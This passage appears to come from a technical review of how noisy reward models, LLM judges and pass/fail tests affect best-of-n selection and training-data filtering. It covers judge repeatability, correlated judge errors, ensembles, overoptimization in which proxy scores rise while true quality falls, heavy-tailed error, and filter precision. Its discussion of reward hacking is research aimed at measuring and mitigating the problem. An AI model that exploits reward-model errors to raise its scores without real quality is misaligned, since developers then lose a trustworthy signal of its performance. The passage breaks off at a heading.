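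Asking the judge to compare two responses directly can help. In Landesberg's best-of-2 test, this cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%. The improvement didn't carry over to a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the extra comparisons.

Filtering a whole pool also depends on how scores compare across prompts, but Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found large offsets in practice. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores lay between prompts, compared with almost none of the variance in human ratings.

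Removing such offsets before filtering can make the kept responses worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on the older HelpSteer dataset, where about a quarter of the variance in ratings is between prompts. They kept the top 30% of the pool as scored by each of six reward models. With raw scores, the kept responses averaged 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separately sampled responses, lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. The offsets therefore contained real information about which prompts had good responses.

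Filtering on the raw scores favoured prompts with the best-rated responses, and removing the offsets moved selections away from them. Whether this is desirable depends on the purpose of the filter. Some of these prompts may be easy, and more examples of easy prompts may teach the model little. A preliminary fine-tuning comparison found no difference between models trained on selections made with and without the offsets.

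A reward model can also be better at ranking responses to the same prompt but worse at comparing responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small reward model, one that learned each prompt's average rating and one that ignored it. The second version correctly ordered slightly more pairs of responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the pool were rated 0.12 points lower.

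### Repeatability and validity

An easy way to check a scorer is to score the same items twice and measure repeatability, the share of score variance that persists on rescoring. Repeatability counts idiosyncratic and systematic error along with true quality, so it is an upper limit on reliability. Breeders likewise use the repeatability of an animal's records as an upper limit on heritability. If a reward model always gives the same input the same score, repeatability is 1 and the limit is uninformative.

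Judges often give different verdicts when run again on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each on pairs of chatbot conversations. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On a separate test, in which judges checked summaries for factual consistency, turning off random sampling made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

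High repeatability doesn't guarantee high validity, which is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays. Averaging at most two calls was enough for a dependability of 0.80, where 1 means perfectly reproducible scores. But correlations with human scores were only 0.47 to 0.56, and Sunkavalli concluded that "replication sharpens a biased number". Noise in the human scores also lowers those correlations, so the judges' validity is probably somewhat higher than the correlations suggest.

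Rescoring can raise a judge's accuracy, ρ, to at most ρ divided by the square root of its repeatability. For a judge with an accuracy of 0.50 and a repeatability of 0.80, that limit is 0.56, no matter how many calls are made.

### Averaging several scores

Averaging works much better when each score has its own independent error. If one score has reliability h², the Spearman-Brown formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average of k scores:

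$$h_k^2 = \frac{k\,h^2}{1 + (k-1)\,h^2}$$

Averaging k scores of the same response leaves the quality component unchanged and divides the error variance by k. If each score has a reliability of 0.3, the average of four has a reliability of 0.63.

The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single rating from that of an average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that the average of three human ratings in HelpSteer2 has a reliability of 0.71 to 0.76. That implies 0.45 to 0.51 for a single rater, about the same as a scorer with 75% agreement.

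When errors overlap, k scores are worth fewer than k independent ones. If every pair of errors has correlation c, the effective number is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,c}$$

and replacing k with k_eff in the Spearman-Brown formula gives the correct reliability. As k grows, k_eff approaches 1/c, so a correlation of 0.4 would limit any panel to the equivalent of 2.5 independent scores.

Different language models make strongly correlated errors when they judge the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The best single judge did about as well as the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

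*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, each getting 91% to 93% of pairs right, but their error correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Both papers measured right-or-wrong votes, so the numbers apply only roughly to averaged scores. If they applied exactly, averaging ten scores with a reliability of 0.3 each would give a reliability of 0.60 at an error correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.81 if the errors were independent.

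*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference data. But when one reward model picked the best of n responses, reward models from other pretraining runs rated its choices much lower than those from the same run did. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared errors that measuring accuracy on held-out data didn't detect.

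Averaging reward models from different pretraining runs helped more than averaging models from the same run. In best-of-n selection of summaries, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's responses 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. Some errors were common to all the runs. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model against such an ensemble, about half its answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data, and every reward model in the ensemble rewarded the change.

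*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) reported larger gains. With five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, best-of-n reached a gold reward up to about 30% higher than with a single model. When a quarter of the training labels were corrupted, the advantage grew to about 75%. This fits the Spearman-Brown prediction that averaging helps most when single scores are unreliable. But the study selected from as many as 12,500 responses, so part of the advantage came from avoiding the decline in gold reward that strong selection can cause. With corrupted labels, a plain average still suffered that decline, while taking the lowest of the five scores or penalising disagreement prevented it. Later methods, reviewed in *UMM-RM* (2025), reduce the computation ensembles need by sharing most of the network between members or by averaging the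 parameters of several reward models into one.

### More responses or more scores per response

Suppose a developer can make 64 scoring calls per prompt, and each score has a reliability of 0.3. The developer could score 64 different responses once each, or score fewer responses several times each and average the scores. Scoring more responses raises the selection intensity, while scoring each response more times raises the reliability of its average score. The quality gain, in standard deviations of true quality, is the selection intensity times the square root of the average score's reliability.

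| Responses × scores each | Selection intensity | Reliability of the average | Quality gain, independent errors | Quality gain, error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 2.34 | 0.30 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 32 × 2 | 2.07 | 0.46 | 1.41 | 1.25 |
| 16 × 4 | 1.77 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.42 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.94 |

When errors are independent, the two middle options give nearly the same quality. Sixteen responses with four scores each would usually be the better choice, because the developer generates only half as many responses. The error share is also lower, at 37% instead of 54%.

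A developer who relied on the reward scores would choose the worse option. Scoring 64 responses once raises the average score of the kept data by 4.28, in the same units, while scoring 16 responses four times raises it by only 2.22, even though the second option produces better data.

With an error correlation of 0.5, as in the last column, it is best to use the calls to score 64 different responses once each. Scoring 32 responses twice is better only if the error correlation is below about 0.37. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation is below that level among the ten open-weight judges and above it among the three leading models. Repeated calls to one judge share all of its persistent errors, so their correlation may well be even higher. If a reward model always gives the same response the same score, the correlation is 1 and calls after the first add no information.

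## What happens to the error share when selection gets stronger?

In experiments that increase n to very large values, gold reward rises at first and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising, so error must make up a growing share of the gain. These results contradict the normal model, in which best-of-64 has the same error share as best-of-4 and every extra sample improves the response that the developer keeps. How soon the error share starts to change depends on which assumption of the normal model fails.

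### A scale for selection strength

The number of samples is an awkward measure of selection strength, because adding 12 samples to 4 matters far more than adding 12 to 1,000. Researchers instead use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of responses. It is the logarithm of the factor by which selection made a response more likely, averaged over the selected responses.

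For best-of-n the divergence has an exact formula. Take a response that outscores a fraction u of the base model's responses. It wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms and no tied scores. The divergence is 0.64 for best-of-4, 1.84 for best-of-16, 3.17 for best-of-64 and 5.91 for best-of-1,000. It depends only on n, so it measures how hard the developer selects and not how well.

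Gains grow roughly as the square root of the divergence. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n), and the divergence is close to log n − 1. For every n from 2 to 1,000, the selection intensity i is about 1.3 times the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues call that square root d and plot their results against it.

On this scale the normal model predicts two nearly straight lines through the origin, about 1.3σ_r·d for the rise in score and about 1.3ρσ_q·d for the quality gain. Their ratio doesn't depend on d, so the error share is constant. If the quality line bends downwards while the score line stays straight, the error share is rising.

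### Gold reward that rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n then selected responses by the proxy's score, and the gold model scored the winners. The average gold reward followed a simple curve:

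$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gold reward rises at first with slope α, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running best-of-60,000, so the larger experiment tested the formula on data they hadn't used to choose it.

The gold score changes much less smoothly on individual prompts than on average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a passage about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

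Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of failure. The proxy's own score rises roughly in proportion to d, with a slope steeper than α. They attribute the gap between that slope and α to selection on noise, which is already present under weak selection, and most of β to the proxy failing on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, which fits this interpretation.

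This split is imprecise, though. A proxy that rewards a feature correlated with quality would also lower α, so the shortfall includes some systematic error. The size of the shortfall also depends on how the researchers rescaled the proxy scores. The proxy's curve is slightly nonlinear, enough that a straight-line fit predicted it poorly.

The formula still gives a rough estimate of how the error share changes. If the proxy's score rises linearly with d, at slope s, the share of the gain that is quality is (α − βd)/s. This share falls steadily and reaches half its initial value when gold reward peaks. Suppose error makes up half the gain under very weak selection and gold reward peaks at n = 1,000. The error share is then 58% for best-of-4, 64% for best-of-16, 68% for best-of-64 and 75% at the peak. The error share therefore rises even if a developer stops well before the peak.

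Past its peak, gold reward declines slowly as the number of samples grows. In the same example, it would return to its starting level only at twice the peak's d, or about 50 billion samples.

Using a better model to write the responses didn't make the proxy's errors worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, selection raised the gold reward less because the responses were better to begin with. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

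Independent normal noise can't make the gold reward fall as selection gets stronger, as the breeder's equation implied. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to independent errors with any log-concave distribution, including the Laplace, which has fatter tails than the normal. A decline therefore requires an error distribution with heavier tails than these, or errors that depend on the quality of the response.

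### A ceiling set by the preference data

Even without a decline, a reward model can run out of information. The more comparisons it has learned from, the finer the differences it can detect, and selecting harder than that adds score without adding quality. Aouad and colleagues worked out how high the ceiling is. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the divergence that the developer allows, the attainable gain in quality grows as

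$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The proof that no method can do better combines two limits. It models the true qualities of all possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ.

The first limit comes from the divergence. A standard inequality says that moving a distribution by divergence K can raise the average of any quantity f by a limited amount:

$$E_{\text{new}}[f] \le K + \log E_{\text{old}}[e^{f}]$$

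Let f be t times the response's quality above the mean, where t is positive. Quality is normal before selection, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the smallest value of this bound over t is σ√(2K). For best-of-16, the bound is 1.92 standard deviations, while a perfect scorer achieves 1.77.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In this model, the data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, selection finds the best compared response that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt, there are about 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits.

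To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by their gold model. They generated 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts, then found the n that gave the highest gold reward. In another arm, they sampled the labels from the gold model's preference probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them.

| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M |
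|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 |

The table gives the share of variation in the best-of-n peak that each formula explains. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fits far worse than √log M (0.57 and 0.80 in the first row). For the smallest reward model, though, log M fits about as well as √log M. For the two larger reward models with exact labels, √log M fits better by a statistically significant margin. Returns to more comparisons clearly diminish quickly, but the exact curve is less certain.

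If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by 40%, and doubling to 600,000 would add less than 3%. The formula is less useful for choosing n, because p is unknown. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, log M equals the divergence of best-of-n sampling with n = 800,000, which is far beyond any practical setting. A small p would make the ceiling much lower.

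The proof also leaves out generalisation, except through p. It assumes that nothing is known about a response that appears in no comparison, but the real reward models were scoring new responses to new prompts throughout. The good fit is therefore better evidence that the formula describes the results than that the proof correctly explains why the formula holds.

### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when a developer accepts only responses that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold, assuming that error is independent of quality. Suppose error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and its tails are sufficiently heavier than those of quality. The average quality of the accepted responses then falls back to the average of all responses, so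 in the limit the whole gain in score is error. If error instead has tails lighter than any exponential, as normal error does, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

When error is normally distributed, a high score is more likely to come from both quality and error than from error alone, and the difference grows with the score. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1 and a response scores 8 points above average, an even split between the two is about nine million times as likely as a response of average quality overrated by 8 points. If error instead follows a heavy-tailed Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, the overrated average response is about 200 times as likely as the even split.

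An exact formula in Gui and colleagues gives the effect on best-of-n. If Q(u) is the average quality of responses that outscore a fraction u of the others, the average quality of the winner is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The table applies it to these two kinds of error. Both have a standard deviation of 1, the same as quality, so reliability is one half in every row.

| Samples | Rise in score, normal error | Quality gain, normal error | Error share | Rise in score, heavy-tailed error | Quality gain, heavy-tailed error | Error share |
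|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 50% | 2.52 | 1.24 | 51% |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 50% | 3.76 | 1.32 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 50% | 8.33 | 0.65 | 92% |

At 16 samples, the average quality gain is almost the same under normal and heavy-tailed error. With heavy-tailed error, it peaks at around 40 samples and then declines. By 1,000 samples, it is lower than the 0.73 gained by best-of-4 under normal error. Yet the gain in reward score is larger under heavy-tailed error at every sample size.

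The damage appears only at large n because only the highest scores are misleading. In the heavy-tailed case, a response that scores 3 points above average is 1.5 points better than average, just as with normal error, but one that scores 8 points above average is only about half a point better. Best-of-16 seldom selects a response with such a high score, while best-of-1,000 often does. Gui and colleagues show more generally that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. Testing a reward model on a set of responses therefore cannot show that it is safe for an n larger than the number of responses in the set.

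Other simulations confined quality to a fixed range. With normal error, best-of-n kept improving up to the largest n tested, 512. With Laplace error, quality plateaued. With Student t error, quality always declined within 512 samples when there were six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

Best-of-n has some built-in protection, because it can't make any response more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n's score grows only as a power of log n when the tails, which can be heavier than exponential, are lighter than the t-distribution's. Reinforcement learning has no such cap on individual responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily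 high average score with almost no divergence from the original model, by producing a very overrated response on rare occasions.

### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. The smaller one gave roughly normal scores to random strings of tokens. The larger one's scores for random strings were ambiguous, and a search for inputs with extreme scores found none large enough to matter. They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed error. The evidence is indirect because they measured the distribution of scores, not errors, but heavy-tailed error would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too.

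Estimates of tail shape are also imprecise. A common method uses a shape parameter that is zero for exponential tails and positive for heavy ones. According to a formula in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), an estimate from the top 1% of 16,000 scores would have a standard error of about 0.08 if the true value were zero. That is precise enough to detect the heavy tail of the t-distribution in the table, whose shape parameter is 0.33, but the estimate would often miss the tail of a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, whose parameter is 0.1.

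If the tails are light, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality are not independent, but they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Later measurements support the first explanation. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a response-writing model. The problems were in mathematics and programming, so every response was either correct or incorrect. All the reward models gave correct responses higher scores on average, but for most reward models the scores of incorrect responses often varied more.

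That pattern is enough to cause a decline, even if both sets of scores are normal. With a few samples, correct responses usually win because their average is higher. With many samples, the winner comes from the extreme top of the scores, where the more variable group dominates. Yano and colleagues estimate that the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at about

$$n^\star = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

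where a is the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect responses, and b is the difference between the standard deviations of their scores. The result is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose the averages differ by 1 and correct scores have a standard deviation of 1. If incorrect scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the crossover comes at roughly 270,000 samples. At 1.3 it comes at about 260, and at 1.5 at about 7. The formula is only approximate, particularly at small n, but it suggests why one reward model can withstand thousands of samples while another fails within a few dozen.

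Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for quality on a continuous scale. If the error is normally distributed and varies most for responses of one particular quality, best-of-n eventually selects responses of that quality, however bad they are. In one of their simulations, this happened even though the scorer ranked responses well overall, with an accuracy of 0.83, and would have scored well on a benchmark of ordinary pairs.

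Declines in success rate seem uncommon at practical values of n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of checkable tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score succeeded more often than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation, where one reward model did best with two samples and three others already did worse than random choice with two. On two sets of mathematics problems with 256 responses each, none of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when it could see both question and answer. Yano and colleagues found declines more often, but they drew up to 10,000 samples.

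These tests can detect a decline in quality, but they don't directly measure the error share. The share can rise substantially while quality is still improving, as the calculation from Gao and colleagues' curve showed.

### Selecting less, or scoring more cautiously

One remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled prompts to find reward models whose top scores were unreliable and choose a lower n for them, then tested that choice on the other half. This raised the success rate by 9 percentage points over best-of-32 in the six bad combinations. The average improvement across all 65 was under 1 point, since most needed no limit. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It splits the scores into a high and a low group, treats them as the correct and incorrect responses, and stops if the low group is more variable and n has passed the estimated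 crossover. The rule helped on problems where accuracy would otherwise have declined.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, stop sampling for a different reason. They train the reward model on choices in which people could reject every response, so its score also indicates whether a response is acceptable. Ordinary best-of-n doesn't check this, and in their test on movie reviews it selected unacceptable responses more than twice as often at 32 samples as at one. Sampling in small batches and accepting only responses above a threshold cut these failures by 70%.

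Another approach is to make the reward model more pessimistic about the responses it is most likely to overrate. As with shrinkage, the correction can change which response wins only if it differs between responses. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses best-of-n to find responses that the reward model may be overrating. At each training step, the current reward model picks the best of n responses, and training lowers the scores of those picks relative to responses from a reference model. A second term in the training objective keeps the reward model consistent with the human preference data. Together, these terms should remove the lead of response types that win only because they are overrated and preserve the lead of types that the preference data support.

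The test used summaries of online posts and models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared each selected summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred the selected summary.

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The pessimistic reward model did better at every n, but the results don't show that it prevented a decline, because the ordinary reward model was still improving at 128 samples. The gap between the two had shrunk from 9.8 points to 2.6 by then, so pessimism seems to have helped mostly with choosing among a few responses.

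Reinforcement learning gave a clearer test because it can move the model much further from its starting point. With no penalty on divergence, training against the ordinary reward model reduced the win rate from 25.6% to 7.2%, while training against the pessimistic one raised it to 40.8%. When Xu and colleagues restored the usual divergence penalty, training against the ordinary reward model gave a win rate of 40.2%, so on this task limiting the optimisation worked about as well as correcting the reward model.

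## What if the filter only passes or fails each sample?

When unit tests, answer checks or yes/no judges filter the data, the noise in the kept samples consists of false positives, which are wrong responses that the filter passed. False negatives, which are correct responses that the filter failed, never reach the training data. Precision, π, is the fraction of passing samples that are correct, and it is the equivalent of a graded score's reliability.

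### Precision falls on hard problems

Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. The filter passes a fraction t of correct responses (the true positive rate) and a fraction f of wrong ones (the false positive rate). Of all the responses, a fraction pt are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and pass, so

$$\pi = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, a filter with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 applied to a thousand responses passes 180 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.69. If the model solves the problem only 5% of the time, the filter passes 45 correct responses and 95 wrong ones, and precision drops to 0.32. A filter that is equally accurate on every problem therefore passes the largest share of wrong responses on the hardest problems.

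We can compare a pass/fail filter with a reward model by giving each sample a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and a quality of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The selection differential is then 1 minus the pass rate. The quality gain is π − p, where π is the fraction of passing samples that are correct and p is the fraction of all samples that are correct.

| Success rate (p) | Precision (π) | Quality gain | Error share |
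|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 92% |

Real test suites show the same pattern. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) had language models write programs for 1,253 competition problems and checked the programs against the competitions' official verdicts. The table gives the precision of the tests in TACO, an existing dataset, and of the harder tests that He and colleagues generated.

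| Problem difficulty | TACO tests, 7B model | TACO tests, GPT-4o | Harder tests, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 76% | 97% | 95% |
| 3 | 54% | 91% | 71% |
| 4 and above | 18% | 63% | 56% |

The same TACO tests are much less precise for the weaker model, whose success rate is lower. The tests' false positive rate on its programs may also be higher. He et al. suggest that weaker programmers more often write programs that work but run too slowly, which small tests don't catch.

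On hard problems, it can be worth rejecting some correct responses to remove wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a problem where stronger tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also lowered the share of correct solutions that passed from 100% to 80.52%. If we use these rates as the filter's f and t, and the model solves the problem 5% of the time, the stronger tests raise precision from 0.21 to 0.59.

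### Larger sampling budgets bring in harder problems

For a single problem, precision doesn't depend on how many samples the developer draws. But drawing more samples changes which problems enter the training data, because a problem contributes nothing until at least one response passes. If there are equal numbers of problems that the model solves 20% of the time, 5% of the time and never, and the developer uses the same filter as before and keeps one passing response per problem, the share of kept responses that are correct falls from 44% with two samples per problem to 36% with 16. The chance that a problem the model never solves produces a passing response, which is always wrong, rises from 19% to 81%.

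Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, analyse this effect for problems where the first pass comes on the Nth attempt. They assume that every correct response passes, that f is the same for all problems, and that all success rates are equally likely beforehand. Under these assumptions, they prove that the expected chance that this pass is a false positive rises strictly with N, because a long run of failures is evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

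They also measured the effect by having an 8-billion-parameter model answer mathematics problems up to eight times each. Three mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 passing responses from each of three groups, without knowing which group a response came from. They rejected 28% of the responses to problems that had a pass within two attempts, 35% where the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. Two language models that judged larger samples showed the same trend but had much lower rejection rates, 6.7% to 12.6% for one of them. Since the original filter compared final answers with a reference, most of the rejected responses probably had the right answer but faulty reasoning. Such responses are false positives only if true quality includes the reasoning.

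It is less clear that the extra false positives make larger budgets a bad idea. Rao and colleagues trained models on pairs of passing and failing responses over four rounds. Going from 2 to 16 samples lowered a Llama model's average score from 21.7 to 20.7 but raised a Qwen model's from 56.7 to 57.8. When they fixed the number of training pairs at 5,000, the Llama model scored 21.3 with 2 samples and 21.4 with 16.

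In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers with "0". Drawing 16 samples produced a response matching the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% for two samples. Yet the model trained with 16 samples finished at 19.1% accuracy, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with two. They attribute the poor result at two samples to a shortage of usable pairs. The additional problems from a larger sampling budget can evidently help more than the false positives hurt.

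### Filtering games by whether they launch

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a filter's precision affects a model trained on the samples that pass. In the first experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote complete projects for the Godot game engine from one-paragraph briefs. The filter passed a project only if it launched without errors.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 111 reference projects. In each round, the latest model made eight attempts at every training brief, and they kept up to two per brief that launched cleanly. They then retrained the base model on the reference projects plus the kept ones. The test used 25 briefs from four game families absent from the training data.

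| Model | Launches cleanly | Launches and implements the brief | Second as share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 8.8% | 5.0% | 57% |
| Round 1 | 13.6% | 7.4% | 54% |
| Round 2 | 30.9% | 12.4% | 40% |
| Round 3 | 42.2% | 14.4% | 34% |

Repeating the three rounds with three other training seeds gave similar launch rates, averaging 43.7% at the end.

The middle column comes from a judge model that played no part in the training. The share of the model's games that the judge accepted nearly tripled, while the share that launched rose almost fivefold. If true quality means a working game that matches the brief, the launch check's precision on the model's output fell from about 57% to 34%. The judge may be too strict, since it accepted only 19 of the 25 reference projects for the test briefs, but strictness alone wouldn't explain the fall.

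To isolate the filter's effect, Zhou and colleagues repeated the first round with a looser check that opened the project and ignored errors in its scripts. It passed 887 of 888 attempts, only 73 of which launched cleanly. They kept 67 projects, as many as in the original first round, and 54 of them were broken. The resulting model's projects launched cleanly 8.6% of the time, no better than before the round, so loosening the filter erased the whole gain.

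However, two datasets with perfect pass rates can differ in quality. When the researchers replaced the 67 clean projects from the first round with 67 clean ones by a later model, the launch rate was 22.4% instead of 13.6%. Every project in both sets had passed the same check, so the later ones must have been better in ways the check doesn't measure.

### What wrong samples cost

Zhou and colleagues made a finer measurement using introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. The 4-billion-parameter model initially solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems on the first try. The researchers built training sets of 1,300 of its own programs, varying only the fraction that passed every unit test. They replaced right programs with wrong ones for the same problems, so the mix of problems stayed the same. They trained 23 models on each set.

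| Precision of the training set | Gain in success rate (points) | Gain if exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 0.875 | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 0.75 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. This was also true on the 320 held-out problems that the researchers added after finalizing their analysis on the first 150.

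"Precision" here means the fraction of programs that pass the APPS tests. He and colleagues report that 60% of programs passing those tests are wrong, though the figure may be lower for the introductory problems. If the tests miss the same fraction of errors in every training set, correcting for them lowers all five precisions by the same factor, and the gain is still proportional to true precision.

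The simplest explanation for why the gain is proportional to precision is that wrong programs displace right ones. With the number of samples fixed at 1,300, a set with a precision of 0.5 has 650 right programs instead of 1,300. If each right program adds the same amount and the wrong ones add nothing, the gain is half as large. Another experiment, with 944 programs, shows that displacement is only part of the explanation.

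| Training set | Change compared with 944 right programs (points) |
|---|---|
| 708 right | −0.91 |
| 708 right, with 236 of them repeated | +0.40 |
| 708 right and 236 wrong | −2.17 |

Repeating correct programs fully made up for the missing ones, so the missing programs apparently mattered only because they left fewer training steps on correct ones. Wrong programs use up those steps. They also seem to do some direct harm, since the set with 236 wrong programs did 1.27 points worse than the set that left them out. The estimates are uncertain (the −0.91 could be zero), but the lost steps and the direct harm look about equally important.

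If a developer keeps every sample that passes, loosening the filter adds wrong samples without displacing right ones, so the only harm is the direct harm from training on the wrong samples.

Proportionality is also surprising if we think of training as imitation. A set whose precision equals the model's own success rate should then bring no improvement, because the quality gain in the data, π − p, is zero. The right programs came from only 527 of the 1,500 training problems. If the model solved about 20% of all the training programs it attempted, it must have solved close to 60% of those it attempted on these 527. A set with only a quarter of its programs right is far below that rate, yet training on it raised the success rate by 1.89 points. Extra practice alone doesn't explain this, because training on a set with no right programs changed the success rate by −0.10 points. Perhaps right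 programs for a problem resemble each other more than wrong ones do, so their effects add up while the effects of wrong ones partly cancel.

Wrong programs also differ in how wrong they are. Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,300 programs that each passed at least half of the tests but not all of them, and the success rate rose by 2.11 points. In the same comparison, 1,300 programs that passed every test raised it by 5.15 points. The first set has a precision of zero if only programs that pass every test count as correct, but it produced about 40% of the larger gain. A filter that lets through near misses will therefore lose less of the gain than one would expect from its precision.

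### Rejecting correct samples

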